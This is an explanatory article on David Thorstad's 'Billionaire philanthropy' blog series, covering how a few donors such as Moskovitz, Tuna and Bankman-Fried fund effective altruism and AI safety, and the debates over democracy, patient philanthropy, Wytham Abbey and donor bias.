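# David Thorstad's "Billionaire philanthropy" series: donor influence in effective altruism and AI safety

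## The series, its author and the donors it discusses

"Billionaire philanthropy" is a series of blog posts by David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University. He started it in December 2022 on his blog, Reflective Altruism, and published the seventh post in November 2024. He discusses why very rich people give, how governments tax and regulate their giving, and how much influence it should bring them, both in a democracy and within the effective altruism movement.

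Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find and fund the ways of helping others that do the most good. It took shape around 2010, and much of its early money went to cheap, well-tested help for very poor people, such as bed nets against malaria. Many effective altruists have since come to think that the long-term future matters more and that the money should go to reducing the biggest threats to it, above all artificial intelligence. The movement's donors now pay for a good deal of AI safety, which is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems.

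The series is relevant to AI safety mainly because the same few people fund both AI safety and effective altruism. Thorstad writes about philanthropy in general, with examples going back to ancient Rome, and about effective altruism in particular. His own summaries of the posts don't mention AI. Readers have to extend his arguments to AI safety themselves, on the grounds that a worry about how these donors influence a charitable movement might also apply to how they influence a research field.

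### Thorstad and his blog

Thorstad has himself been paid from the philanthropic money he writes about. After a doctorate at Harvard, he took a research job in 2020 at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford University institute for academic work on how to do the most good. The job included work on longtermism, roughly the view that making the long-term future go well should be a top moral priority. He moved to Vanderbilt as an assistant professor in 2023, though a later episode of the podcast Bio(un)ethical, *#18 David Thorstad*, still introduced him as a senior affiliate of the Oxford institute.

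In an October 2025 interview with the podcast Into AI Safety, Thorstad said that effective altruists' money had paid for most of his Oxford post. He said that at the time of the interview he held a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker financed largely by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and that he had taken many similar grants. He gave this as an example of how far donors' money goes in academia, which has little money of its own. He also gave the movement some credit, saying that it pays critics like him partly because it knows it could be wrong.

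His disagreement with effective altruists starts from a lot of common ground. In the *Blog update* that Thorstad posted in May 2023, he listed the views that he accepts or has sympathy for:

- consequentialism, on which outcomes decide whether an act is right;
- totalism, on which extra happy lives make the world better, in proportion to the happiness in them;
- maximising expected value, which means weighting each possible outcome by its probability and choosing the option with the highest total;
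- fanaticism, the technical name for the view that a tiny chance of an enormous good can beat a certainty of a modest one.

On the last of these he sounded less sure by October 2025, when he told Into AI Safety that he wasn't clear where he stood. Thorstad accepts most of these premises but doubts longtermism, which many people infer directly from premises like them. He also thinks that effective altruists greatly overestimate existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some comparably permanent catastrophe.

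In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad first assumes that every century carries the same risk *r* of ending humanity and that each century we survive is worth *v*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which at a risk of 20% per century is only four times the value of a single century. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the expected value by *fv*, regardless of *r*. Even eliminating this century's risk entirely (*f* = 1) gains no more than the value of one century, because the risk in later centuries is unchanged. For the gain to be astronomical, the risk must be high now, then fall very low and stay there for a very long time. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, and he finds the arguments for it weak.

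If Thorstad is right, donors who moved their money toward existential risk did so on poor grounds. He told Into AI Safety that effective altruism and movements like it had shifted hundreds of millions of dollars a year, "if not billions", to AI safety from work such as saving lives at about $5,000 each. The upper figure looks too high, since the podcast's host, Jacob Haimes, estimated in the same episode that all AI safety funding in 2024 came to about $180 million. The series doesn't depend on whether longtermism is right. A longtermist could still think that a handful of billionaires have too much influence over the movement, and a sceptic could think that donors have every right to spend their money on poor causes.

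Thorstad launched the blog with a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, titled *New blog* and dated 20 December 2022. Its stated purpose was to use academic research to improve the movement and the world around it. The blog was originally called Ineffective Altruism. A forum reader objected to the name almost at once, and Thorstad had dropped it by May 2023. He said it had "hit much harder" than he intended and had misled readers about how serious the blog was. It also overlapped with earlier online arguments that he wanted to stay out of. He meant the new name to suggest his approach, which is to write long posts, often 3,000 to 5,000 words, that work through academic literature. Most of his readers are effective altruists, but he says that he isn't one and that he keeps some distance from the forum for that reason.

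### The posts

| Part | Subject | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction | By 20 December 2022 |
| 2 | Philanthropy and democracy | Between 20 December 2022 and 14 May 2023 |
| 3 | Patient philanthropy | Same period |
| 4 | Donors' motives | Same period |
| 5 | Sources of the donated wealth | Same period |
| 6 | Extravagant spending | After 14 May 2023 |
| 7 | Donor discretion | 14 November 2024 |

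Part 1 introduces the series. In his descriptions of it on the forum, Thorstad asks two broad questions, what role billionaire philanthropists play within effective altruism and within society, and what role they should play. He then breaks these into narrower questions about what drives the donors, how the state taxes and regulates them, and what kinds of influence a democratic society should let them have. Some of these are questions of fact and others are questions of value, and the two need different evidence. Tax law and the history of foundations can settle how a state treats donors, but not how much power a donor ought to have.

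Parts 2 to 6 address the questions roughly in order. Part 2 covers the tension between large private giving and democratic government. Part 3 covers patient philanthropy, the practice of investing money for decades or centuries to give away a larger sum later. Part 4 discusses the donors themselves and why they give, and Part 5 discusses how the origin of a fortune might morally limit its use. Part 6 covers lavish spending by the organisations that receive the money. In April 2023, the series was one of three topics in the podcast episode *Astronomical Value, Existential Risk, and Billionaire Philanthropy with David Thorstad* (2023), from Critiques of EA.

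The dates of the middle posts are not entirely clear. In the May 2023 update, Thorstad described Parts 1 to 5 as published and said he had drafted two more, on "wasteful spending" and on donor discretion. But Thorstad (2024), looking back on the series that December in a second *Blog update*, placed the first six posts between late 2022 and early 2023. Part 6 must have come out somewhat later than that if it was still a draft in mid-May.

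The draft on donor discretion then went unpublished for a year and a half. Donor discretion is a donor's freedom to decide which causes, projects and people receive the money, and Part 7 discusses how donors tend to use it. The post drew the liveliest discussion on the forum, after a reader posted a link there with Thorstad's summary (Matrice Jacobine, 2024, *Billionaire philanthropy (Part 7)*). At the end of that summary, Thorstad left the rest of his discussion of donor discretion for the next post in the series.

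That post has probably not appeared. In December 2024 Thorstad called Part 7 the first of two posts on the subject and hoped to write the second in 2025, but he added that the series was not his highest priority. Searches turn up no sequel, and Thorstad doesn't mention the series in his forum comments, which run into 2026. This is weak evidence, since a blog post can easily go unmentioned on a forum. He is still interested in the theme, and in the October 2025 interview he talked at length about foundations, tax breaks and what happens when a large funder enters a small field.

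Mostly outside this series, Thorstad has raised the question of whether funding skews research. In the first post of a separate series, Epistemics, which is about how the effective altruism movement forms its beliefs, he briefly discussed how money affects the direction of the movement's thinking.

### The donors and the path of the money

Very few people are at the top of this system. In the summary of Part 7, Thorstad names three: Cari Tuna, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. *Are billionaire philanthropists effective in their altruism*, an essay cross-posted to the forum by its author, counts about 3,028 billionaires in the world and finds only four who have publicly committed to giving along effective altruist lines. With so few, effective altruism hardly dominates big philanthropy, and the movement can lose a large part of its budget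 if one donor goes bankrupt or has a change of mind.

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. His wife, Tuna, is a former reporter at *The Wall Street Journal*. In 2011 they set up Good Ventures, the foundation that became effective altruism's largest funder. Good Ventures does little of its own searching for projects. The couple instead relied on Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell and became a separate organisation in 2017. Its staff chose areas to work in, studied them, looked for people and projects to support, and recommended grants. Good Ventures supplied most of the money.

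The staff make nearly all of the detailed choices, and the donors can't read every proposal. But the staff only recommend grants. The money belongs to the donors until they part with it, so they can decline a grant or rule out a whole area, and everyone below them knows that.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 because it wanted a name that suited its growing work for donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors gave more than $100 million in 2024, still a small amount compared with what Good Ventures gave. By its own account, the organization had directed more than $4 billion in grants since 2014.

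Haimes went through Open Philanthropy's published grants for 2024 and counted about $136 million for AI safety. The figure depends on how the grants are sorted, because he included several AI safety organisations that the grantmaker had filed under a general heading for building up work on global catastrophic risks. By his count, global health and wellbeing received just over twice as much. So even in a year of heavy spending on AI, much of Tuna and Moskovitz's money still went to the kind of work effective altruism started with.

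The money then goes to a grantee, which may be a charity, a university group, a company or sometimes a single researcher. Some grantees pass it on again. A much-debated example is Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that the charity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's core organisations, bought as a venue for meetings. In the forum thread *Why did CEA buy Wytham Abbey*, one reply explained that Open Philanthropy had given most of the money for the purchase. That money came from a fortune made at Facebook and passed through a foundation, a grantmaker and a charity, and people made a choice at each stage.

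Some of the money comes instead from entrepreneurs who join Founders Pledge, an organisation that asks them to promise at least 5% of what they make when they sell their companies. The same cross-posted essay reports $10.8 billion in pledges, of which donors have paid out $1.5 billion. The pledge is legally binding, but it falls due only if the founder sells. The founder may also ignore the organisation's advice and give to any nonprofit.

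The FTX Future Fund was the other big source of money, for less than a year. Bankman-Fried and a few colleagues backed it with wealth from FTX and its sister trading firm. It opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, to projects to improve the long-term future, with AI a high priority. It moved very quickly, and by the end of June it reported 262 grants and investments worth $132 million. It did this partly through "regranting", which gave outside people budgets and let them choose grantees largely on their own judgment. Bankman-Fried had therefore given others a good deal of discretion, though he had chosen the fund's purpose and could stop funding it.

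In early November 2022 FTX customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and the exchange could not pay them. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, saying that they could no longer process grants and had basic doubts about the legitimacy of the business behind the fund. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some grantees had made plans or hired people based on promised grants that they would no longer receive. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024.

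The people running FTX's bankruptcy wanted donated money back for its creditors. Effective Ventures, the charity that had bought Wytham Abbey, agreed to return about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX's side in 2022. Thorstad began his series about a month after FTX collapsed, when effective altruism had just lost one of its two main donors and depended more than ever on the other.

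## Accountability to the public, and where the money comes from and goes

Part 2 of the series is about what Thorstad called, in the May 2023 *Blog update*, the "uneasy relationship" between billionaire philanthropy and democracy. The case for unease usually has three premises:

1. A very large gift gives the donor power over public matters, such as which diseases scientists study or how schools teach.
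2. Tax relief makes the public pay for part of the gift.
3. Voters can't remove the donor or overrule the donor's choices.

Critics conclude that a democracy should limit such gifts, or at least examine them much harder than it does now.

An early American example of this power is Abraham Flexner's 1910 report on medical schools, which the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching commissioned. Flexner wanted to concentrate training in elite university-based schools and close the ones he judged substandard. Training improved, but the blog Third Bit (2026) points out that the changes also closed most of the schools that had trained Black doctors or admitted women in significant numbers. It also says that no democratic process had approved the changes, which is a little unfair, since state licensing boards did much of the enforcing.

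Americans have been able to deduct charitable gifts from their taxable income since 1917. When a donor deducts $100 million at a tax rate of 35%, the government gives up $35 million in tax, while the donor decides where the whole gift goes. The saving is larger on shares that have risen in value, because the donor also avoids capital gains tax. It is smaller for billionaires who report little taxable income, because they have little to deduct from.

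Foundations also have no voters or customers to answer to, and many can last forever. O'Connor, in *Philanthropy and global (dis)order*, quotes a 2018 description of big philanthropy as "unaccountable, non-transparent, donor-directed, perpetual, and tax-subsidised". Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, made the best-known academic version of the argument in his book *Just Giving*. He summarised it in *Rob Reich Responds* (2018), a reply to his reviewers, as a call to scrutinise philanthropy instead of being automatically grateful for it. Reich would keep foundations, but he thinks only two roles justify them: supporting things that majorities neglect, and paying for slow, risky experiments that governments and companies avoid. Effective altruists could fairly say that much of what they fund is experimental in this sense.

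Americans had much the same argument in 1910, when the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller asked Congress for a federal charter for a foundation he would soon endow with $100 million. Some opponents assumed he wanted to distract people from his business practices, according to HistPhil's *Philanthropy and the quest for Civic Competence* (2015), and others feared the foundation would grow strong enough to counter the federal government. Rockefeller offered concessions, including letting a board appointed by Congress veto the foundation's trustees, according to RealClearPolicy's *Is Philanthropy Anti-Democratic?* (2018). Congress still refused. In 1913 New York State gave him a charter without the concessions, which left the public with less control than he had offered.

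In a forum comment from the start of the series, Thorstad himself cited Congress's refusal to show that worries about big donors are old and not specific to effective altruism. Bob Jacobs, who counted four effective altruist billionaires in his cross-posted essay, also credits Thorstad with the points that some nineteenth-century governments restricted foundations because the public couldn't hold them to account, and that a foundation with no end date can build up power for decades. Thorstad doesn't mention Reich in his summaries or forum comments on the series. His aim seems to be reform, since a reader quoted him as wanting rules under which donors use their influence "fairly, effectively, and in a way that does not disempower ordinary citizens".

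### Defences of billionaire giving

The best-known defence is Scott Alexander's *Against Against Billionaire Philanthropy* (2019), published on his blog Slate Star Codex. He estimated that the Gates Foundation may have saved ten million lives, even after discounting the foundation's own figures for tuberculosis and malaria. He argued that if Jeff Bezos sees critics attack Bill Gates's giving with special intensity, Bezos may decide not to give, and another ten million people may die.

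This argument is about the effects of criticism, and it could be right even if all three premises of the democracy argument are true. But nobody knows how much criticism deters donors. Gates has faced plenty of it, and *A New Age of Trillionaire Philanthropy Is Coming. Democracies Should Be Wary* (McKey, 2025) reports that in May 2025 he announced that his foundation would spend $200 billion over two decades and close by 2045. He is only one donor, though, and had committed himself long before.

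Alexander and other defenders also think critics exaggerate donors' power. In 2024 the 50 biggest US donors gave about $16 billion, while the federal budget was almost $7 trillion, more than 400 times as much. A donor who picks very effective charities may also do more good than the government would have done with the same money.

Jacobs accepts the numbers but rejects the conclusion, because $16 billion is still a huge sum for so few people to direct when most Americans could give at most a few hundred dollars a year. He also thinks that philanthropy relieves political pressure, because a billionaire who faces demands for higher taxes or better wages can point to the millions already given. He argues that ordinary government spending isn't the only alternative to philanthropy, and suggests citizens' assemblies, participatory budgeting or referendums on major spending priorities.

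Comparing donors' spending with the whole federal budget does understate their influence. Most of that budget goes on pensions, health care, defence, interest and the like, and a donor who spends very little compared with the government can still supply most of the money in a small field. Jacobs's point about political pressure is harder to assess, because he gives no evidence that taxes would be higher if billionaires gave less.

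One reader replied to Jacobs that his complaint applies to everything billionaires buy, and that people who spend their money on yachts deserve more criticism than people who build opera houses. That seems right about blame, but the worry about power remains, because a donation, unlike a yacht, can bring a charitable deduction and change what a school teaches.

Two other defences question whether big gifts are undemocratic in any way that matters. Cullen (2019) points out in *Defending Philanthropy Against Democracy* that a democracy chose to subsidise philanthropy. New York's history partly supports this. According to Commonplace's *Private Wealth Public Influence*, legislators there repealed the old limits on large charitable bequests after a court overturned one by former governor Samuel Tilden. But voters can regret a choice their legislators made a century ago, and critics like Reich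 are asking them to reconsider it.

The other defence comes from political philosophy. The forum post *High stakes instrumentalism and billionaire philanthropy* argues that almost all mainstream political philosophers would permit undemocratic procedures when these avoid very serious errors. On this view, private donors may step in if voters would neglect malaria or human extinction. A commenter replied that this justifies billionaire philanthropy only if nothing more democratic would avoid the same errors. For example, the law could require a fund to work on global health and let the public decide how to spend it. This is a good reply in principle, although somebody would still have to persuade a legislature to create the fund.

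Readers raised a more practical objection almost as soon as the series began. One told Thorstad that he had to show what was special about effective altruist billionaires, and that any proposal to cut their tax breaks had to consider what governments would do with the money, not what he would like them to do. Thorstad largely agreed that the general worry wasn't special to the movement, but he said that the movement had changed. In its early days, he said, it had little money and encouraged members to take high-paying jobs and donate what they could. The billionaires then made this much less necessary, and their wishes came to guide how the money was spent.

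The reader wasn't persuaded that other sources of money would be better, because governments bring their own problems and a charity that relies on hundreds of thousands of small donors has to work on whatever appeals to the general public. The reader also noted that in 2021, Moskovitz had given more to charities through GiveWell's recommendations than everyone else combined. Thorstad's best answer is probably that a movement can keep a big donor and still limit the donor's say, but he would need to explain how, since donors who dislike the limits can leave.

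### Patient philanthropy

Part 3 is about patient philanthropy, which could make the democratic problem much bigger. In the December 2025 forum post *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard calculated that $10 billion invested at 7% a year would become about $8.68 trillion after a century (10 billion × 1.07¹⁰⁰). At 5%, it would become only about $1.3 trillion. The larger sum exceeds the federal budget for 2024. Even if that budget grew by 2% a year to about $50 trillion, the fund would hold about a sixth of a year's federal spending. Alexander's comparison of scale would then be much less reassuring.

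Bouchard also reports that Thorstad says patient philanthropy is illegal in most Western democracies. Without qualification, this is too strong for the United States and England. A US private foundation must pay out roughly 5% of its investment assets each year. If Bouchard's fund earned 7% and paid out 5%, it would grow by about 2% a year and reach only about $72 billion, less than a hundredth of the larger sum.

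But Americans can avoid this rule with a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that gives the donor an immediate tax deduction and lets the donor recommend grants later. No federal payout rule applies to these accounts. Max_Daniel's forum post *US bill limiting patient philanthropy?* described a Senate bill meant to get money out faster, but according to Bradach's *Slow Philanthropy*, payout requirements for donor-advised funds are still only a proposal. American tax law even favours waiting, because its subsidies become more valuable the longer a charity leaves its assets unspent, according to the law review essay *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*. As evidence of the cost of waiting, the essay reports that a foundation's overhead relative to its grants rises by about 12% when its last living donor dies.

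English law sets no payout percentage. A new charitable trust can generally add income to its capital for only 21 years, and trustees should spend income within a reasonable time. But the limit applies to income such as dividends, not to increases in the value of investments, and it generally doesn't apply to charities set up as companies. The law in both countries makes it harder for a fund to hoard everything for a century but doesn't ban it.

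The economist Philip Trammell, who originated the idea of patient philanthropy, bases his case for it on other people's impatience. People tend to care less about wellbeing just because it comes later, and less about their descendants than about themselves. This could help a patient donor because, in a standard economic model of saving, impatience raises the return on investment. The return is *r* = *δ* + *ηg*, where *δ* is the yearly rate at which people discount later wellbeing, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. A donor who waits a year earns *r*, but the recipients are richer by then, so each dollar does about *ηg* less good. A donor who gives future wellbeing full weight is left with a gain of *δ*. If *δ* is 1% a year, the money does about 2.7 times as much good after a century as it would now.

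Trammell has suggested that a donor to a narrow cause with one other funder of equal size might start spending after about fifty years, while a donor who wants to raise human consumption in general might have to wait a thousand. He admitted that a fund would probably not last that long, though he thought waiting would still maximise expected welfare. He also said that patience would be a bad idea if it is right to value later people less.

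Bouchard objects that poor people could invest the money themselves. If a donor gave them the $10 billion today and they put it in the same index fund, they would have the same $8.68 trillion in a century. They would probably rather spend it on food and medicine, and Bouchard thinks donors should respect this. The other objection is that saving a life may cost much more by then. At $5,500 per life, $10 billion saves at least 1.8 million people now. If the poorest countries become as rich as the United States is today, saving a life there might cost $7.5 million, and the $8.68 trillion would save only about 1.2 million people.

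Trammell replied on 29 December that Bouchard hadn't addressed his argument. Trammell wants to do what is best for people *and their descendants*, which in his view means being more patient than the people themselves prefer. He wasn't committed to waiting exactly 100 years, but claimed that until patient donors control a large share of the funding, there is probably some future time when giving does more good than it does now. Two days later, Bouchard said there was about a 100% chance that patient philanthropy would eventually contribute to outcomes such as plutocracy if governments allowed it. Trammell answered that he had considered such problems at length elsewhere and that they probably didn't outweigh his central point, though he conceded that "they might."

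Trammell has the better argument about preferences, because many of the people he wants to help don't exist yet and can't invest anything. Bouchard's near-certainty about plutocracy is a guess. But the case for waiting depends on an institution staying honest and legal for many decades, which the formula above leaves out. Expectations about AI also matter. *Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience* opposes saving more now, mainly on the grounds that AI as capable as people will probably arrive this century.

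Another reader of Bouchard's post argued that someone can want stricter payout rules for every foundation and still save money while the rules are loose, because giving up the advantage alone would only hurt that person's favourite causes. This position is consistent, and it suggests that Thorstad's worry about democracy is more a matter for legislators than for individual donors.

### Why donors give

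In Part 4, Thorstad asks what motivates billionaires. His summary doesn't give his conclusion, but influence is probably part of the answer. The host of *Podcast interview with David Thorstad on existential risk* (April 2023) described the billionaire part as being about donors who use philanthropy to gain outsized influence.

People have been suspicious of wealthy donors' motives since the opposition to Rockefeller. A modern example is the Giving Pledge, which Gates and Warren Buffett founded. About 240 very rich signatories have promised to give at least half their wealth to charity. The pledge isn't legally binding, and it encourages people to support causes that inspire them personally. When the philosopher Peter Singer asked why it didn't focus more on the global poor, he was told that requiring this might discourage people from joining. Researchers have studied the letters in which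 signatories explain their reasons, but the letters are public, and few donors would admit in them to wanting status or power.

A donor's vanity doesn't make a bed net less effective, and philosophers don't usually require philanthropists to have pure motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines philanthropy as a practice, and it allows for donors who receive honours, perks or tax benefits. Motives can still help predict what donors will fund, since a donor who wants recognition may prefer a building with their name on it to a deworming programme. That gives the public a reason to check where the money goes, but it doesn't show that any particular gift is bad.

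### Where the fortune came from

In the forum comments, Thorstad used climate change to illustrate the subject of Part 5. He imagined a billionaire who got rich in an industry that does a lot to warm the planet, such as cryptocurrency. He asked whether this person could refuse to fund climate work because other causes are more important, or would have to undo the harm first. Some philosophers defend a broader duty of this kind. *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* (Carmichael, 2023) describes "justice philanthropy", in which people compensate for human rights violations that they have collectively caused and benefited from.

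The best reply came from the reader who had questioned the series at its start. The reader argued that even if a polluter owes something, it isn't clear why the money must go to climate work when the victims might prefer other help. A billionaire's harms may also fall mostly on fairly well-off people nearby, so repairing those harms first would mean helping the global poor last. And a charity that refuses the money hardly punishes the polluter, who can give it to an opera house instead, while the children it would have saved lose the most.

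This reply works for legal but harmful businesses, but not for stolen money, because the donor has no right to give away what belongs to someone else. Bankman-Fried's customers had a claim on FTX's money that no malaria charity could outweigh, however effective it was. Recipients who didn't know about the theft did nothing wrong by accepting the gifts, but that doesn't entitle them to keep all of the money.

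Worth magazine reports no evidence that anyone in the effective altruism movement knew of Bankman-Fried's fraud. Thorstad's complaint is broader: he wrote that the movement had played a large part in Bankman-Fried's rise and had shaped his public image, so it couldn't present itself as a mere recipient of his money. One reader thought this was more a case of a few people misjudging one man's character. Carmichael recounts that in September 2022 the pseudonymous Sven Rone had warned that relying on ultra-wealthy donors like Bankman-Fried created possible conflicts with the movement's mission. Rone didn't predict a fraud, but a movement that depends on one man's money has an obvious reason not to look into how he made it.

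### Wytham Abbey and other lavish spending

Part 6 is about extravagance, and Wytham Abbey is the example effective altruists argued about most. The manor house reportedly cost about £15 million, and the magazine The Philosopher puts Open Philanthropy's grant at £17 million. Critics saw a contradiction in a movement that asks people to forgo luxuries to help distant strangers and then buys a mansion for its own meetings. *Reflections on Wytham Abbey* lists concerns about lavish spending, lack of transparency and motivated reasoning, including the convenient belief that comfort makes effective altruists more productive.

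Defenders answered that the money was Moskovitz and Tuna's to spend and that a good venue might host meetings useful enough to justify the expense. They could also have said that the owner can resell a house, so the real cost was the upkeep, any loss on the sale and the good that the money could have done in the meantime. That is probably much less than the headline price. Open Philanthropy and Effective Ventures had agreed beforehand that Open Philanthropy could ask for a sale, and Open Philanthropy later changed its mind about the grant. When Effective Ventures decided to sell, forum readers used the thread *Is there going to be a post-mortem including an explanation* to ask for a public explanation.

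In a comment on *Reflections on Wytham Abbey*, the person who had first questioned the purchase on the forum said they had no strong opinion on the house. They were concerned, with good reason, that the same organisations might make other decisions in the same way, including high-stakes ones about which AI research to support.

Pay is another disputed expense. Thorstad complained on the podcast Into AI Safety that the money moved to AI safety was going on "very expensive salaries in Silicon Valley and Oxford". High pay may be necessary to hire good researchers, because AI companies compete for the same people, and the podcast's host mentioned eight-figure signing bonuses. But that competition doesn't justify spending money on a manor house, and it doesn't show that the research is worth what it costs.

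Spending on the movement itself is especially hard to judge from outside. Insiders enjoy some of the benefits, such as pleasant conferences, and donors rely on insiders to tell them whether the spending is worthwhile. The early forum critic suggested a "community co-pay", in which a billionaire would match only what small and medium donors chose to give for conferences. Members would then have to decide whether a conference was worth more to them than bed nets. Thorstad liked the idea.

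## Whether donors' freedom to choose causes biases the movement

A community co-pay would let ordinary members steer some of a billionaire's money. In Part 7, Thorstad discusses what donors do when nobody else has a say. His summary, which Jacobine posted on the forum, comes down to roughly four premises:

1. A few donors control much of the money available to effective altruism.
2. What those donors think worth funding largely decides which projects get money.
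3. People find it hard to criticise the systems that made them rich, so rich donors tend to leave those systems alone.
4. Donors also carry over views and methods from their own industries to fields where these may not fit.

If all four are true, the movement's priorities probably reflect its donors' backgrounds as well as the evidence. Thorstad is cautious about this, saying that donors' "conservative biases" may explain some of the movement's muted reaction to one kind of criticism, and that it isn't obvious that carrying methods across is healthy. By "conservative" he seems to mean protective of existing institutions, which can also describe donors who vote for the left.

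### Rome and the Gilded Age

Thorstad compares today's donors with donors in two earlier periods. In pagan Rome, rich people gave mainly to their cities. According to the British Library, they paid for baths, aqueducts and temples, had their names inscribed on them, and saw the expense as a political investment. The poor had no special claim on these gifts. Donors sold cheap grain to their fellow citizens, but First Things' *Christian and Pagan Charity* explains that pagans didn't normally regard giving alms to a beggar as generosity. *How St. Augustine replaced philanthropy with charity* (Mirus, 2015) draws on the work of the historian Peter Brown to recount how Christians, above all Augustine, changed the way the rich gave.

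The lesson is probably that a whole class of donors can overlook people whose claim to help seems obvious to later generations. The donors' own position changed less, since Christian givers still gained status from their gifts. But the comparison also supports effective altruists a little, because a moral argument about whom to help changed Roman donors' minds, and effective altruists try to persuade donors the same way today.

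The other comparison is with the American Gilded Age, when the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie wrote the essay "Wealth" (1889). *Are the Gates Open to Carnegie?* reports that Carnegie thought the gap between rich and poor was inevitable and good for society. Soskis, in *Both More and No More*, points out that Carnegie also opposed leaving a fortune to charity at death, partly because the giver could no longer use the skills that had made the money. Carnegie therefore fits the third and fourth premises. According to Ylvisaker (1999), in *Social Justice and the Role of Philanthropy*, one of philanthropy's basic assumptions a century later was still that society could progress without fundamental change to the institutions that sustain philanthropy.

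These examples show that the biases can exist, but not how common or strong they are now. Tuna and Moskovitz also pay a large staff to compare causes, which should correct for some of their blind spots.

### The institutional critique

Thorstad has in mind the institutional critique, the objection that effective altruism neglects changes to political and economic institutions. Srinivasan made a well-known version of it in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, a review of a 2015 book by William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. She complained that MacAskill didn't address the deep sources of misery, such as debt, war and the exploitation of labour. She also thought that leaving the world as it is comforts people who enjoy the status quo, which might partly explain the movement's success. In *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, Schliesser (2024) similarly wondered whether the movement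 avoids political change because it recruits the people who gain most from the current system.

Crary (2021), in *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, describes another possible cause, "measurability bias", which doesn't depend on rich donors. She argues that effective altruists' methods are best at detecting the short-term results of simple projects, and so undervalue slow, collective efforts to change a system. Her example is Animal Charity Evaluators. In 2019 it recommended eight groups that work on farmed animals, and six of them mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming. It explained that it was more confident in its estimates of the short-term effects of such improvements than in estimates of the long-term effects of changing the system.

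Berkey (2017), in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, turned effective altruists' standard reply into a dilemma. If institutional reform is the best use of money, Berkey argues, effective altruists should already support it, and the critique is compatible with their principles. If critics want people to support reform even when something else would do more good, their view is implausible. Srinivasan had herself conceded that effective altruists could in principle end up supporting an anti-capitalist revolution.

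Freiman (2025), in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, adds an argument about what one extra person can achieve. He imagines hundreds of children drowning in a lake while the community builds a fence around it. One more volunteer would make no difference to the fence, because there are either plenty of builders already or far too few. The volunteer should be a lifeguard instead, because they could then save several children. Freiman thinks donating to a malaria charity is like being a lifeguard, and joining a political campaign is usually like working on the fence.

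This works much better for ordinary donors than for billionaires, who could fund a whole project alone. Freiman discusses a case in which two donors could each lift one person out of poverty, or could together fund an immigration campaign that would enrich millions. Neither wants to fund the campaign alone. Freiman suggests a contract under which each donor pledges, say, $5,000, and the campaign gets the money only if pledges reach $10 million. If they don't, each donor gets the $5,000 back with a $200 bonus. A billionaire could give the whole $10 million. Berkey also points out that effective altruists already accept small chances of very large benefits when they fund work on existential risk, so they should be open to political reforms with similar odds.

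Thorstad acknowledges that effective altruists engaged with the critique in detail, but he finds much of their response unsympathetic. He suggests their social and financial position might be part of the reason. He says they aren't greedy, but that most people "find it hard to think ill of the institutions that raised us up".

Reactions to Srinivasan's review ranged from cool to welcoming, though effective altruists could be friendly to her without agreeing with her. When the review appeared, the person who opened the forum's *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better* called it some of the most thoughtful outside criticism in some time and asked others to welcome it.

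### The debate on the forum

The philosopher Richard Chappell objected to Part 7 on 25 November 2024, the day Jacobine's post went up. He said he had never seen a defender of the institutional critique propose specific policies and give evidence for them. In his view, its defenders took anti-capitalist politics for granted and then looked for psychological reasons why anyone would disagree. He wanted Thorstad to argue directly for some other set of priorities.

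David Mathers replied that someone didn't have to want to abolish capitalism to think billionaires were biased against causes that make them look bad. Chappell agreed that this was possible, but thought critics should argue about the issues themselves before accusing anyone of bias. He also thought critics rarely admitted that he and others might have good reasons for rejecting their politics.

A commenter called Jason suggested that "conflict of interest" was a kinder concept than bias. Someone has a conflict of interest when their interests could sway their judgment, whether or not they do. A judge who owns shares in a company shouldn't hear its case, and nobody has to prove that the judge would rule unfairly. Similarly, a critic can point out that billionaires have a stake in the current economic system without claiming to know why they made a particular grant.

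Chappell answered that people would then spend all day accusing each other of vague conflicts of interest. To illustrate, he applied the same reasoning to Thorstad, saying that a humanities professor works among left-wing colleagues and would face great social pressure to lower the status of billionaires, whatever the merits of their giving.

Jason replied that conflicts of interest matter more when outsiders can't check a decision. They hardly matter in chess, because anyone can evaluate the moves, but they matter a lot when a politician votes based on classified information. Between these extremes, he put philosophy near chess and billionaire philanthropy closer to the middle. Thorstad, for example, could not get key information about biological risks, even privately, because the people who had it considered it too dangerous to share. Jason also thought outsiders lacked the information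 to judge whether Good Ventures was wise to put tens of millions of dollars into the Centre for Effective Altruism and related projects.

Chappell insisted that the norms of philosophy still applied, because defenders of the institutional critique publish it as philosophy. That is a fair standard for Crary's articles, but Jason was talking about donors' decisions, where he has the better argument. Readers can check Thorstad's reasoning whatever his colleagues think, but they often can't check the reasoning behind a grant. Thorstad also doesn't control the movement's budget. Jason said he would be just as wary if professors controlled much of the world's philanthropy, since they might overlook the faults of universities.

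Chappell didn't entirely keep to his own rule either. He argued that Crary and her co-authors wanted funding for their friends and political allies. He had some evidence, including what they had said about why they wrote a book against effective altruism, but this is still an explanation of his opponents' motives. In *Critiquing the Critics*, Breeze also looks for reasons why attacks on philanthropists are so persistent, and notes that the public has grown more suspicious of elites, but none of this shows whether the critics are right.

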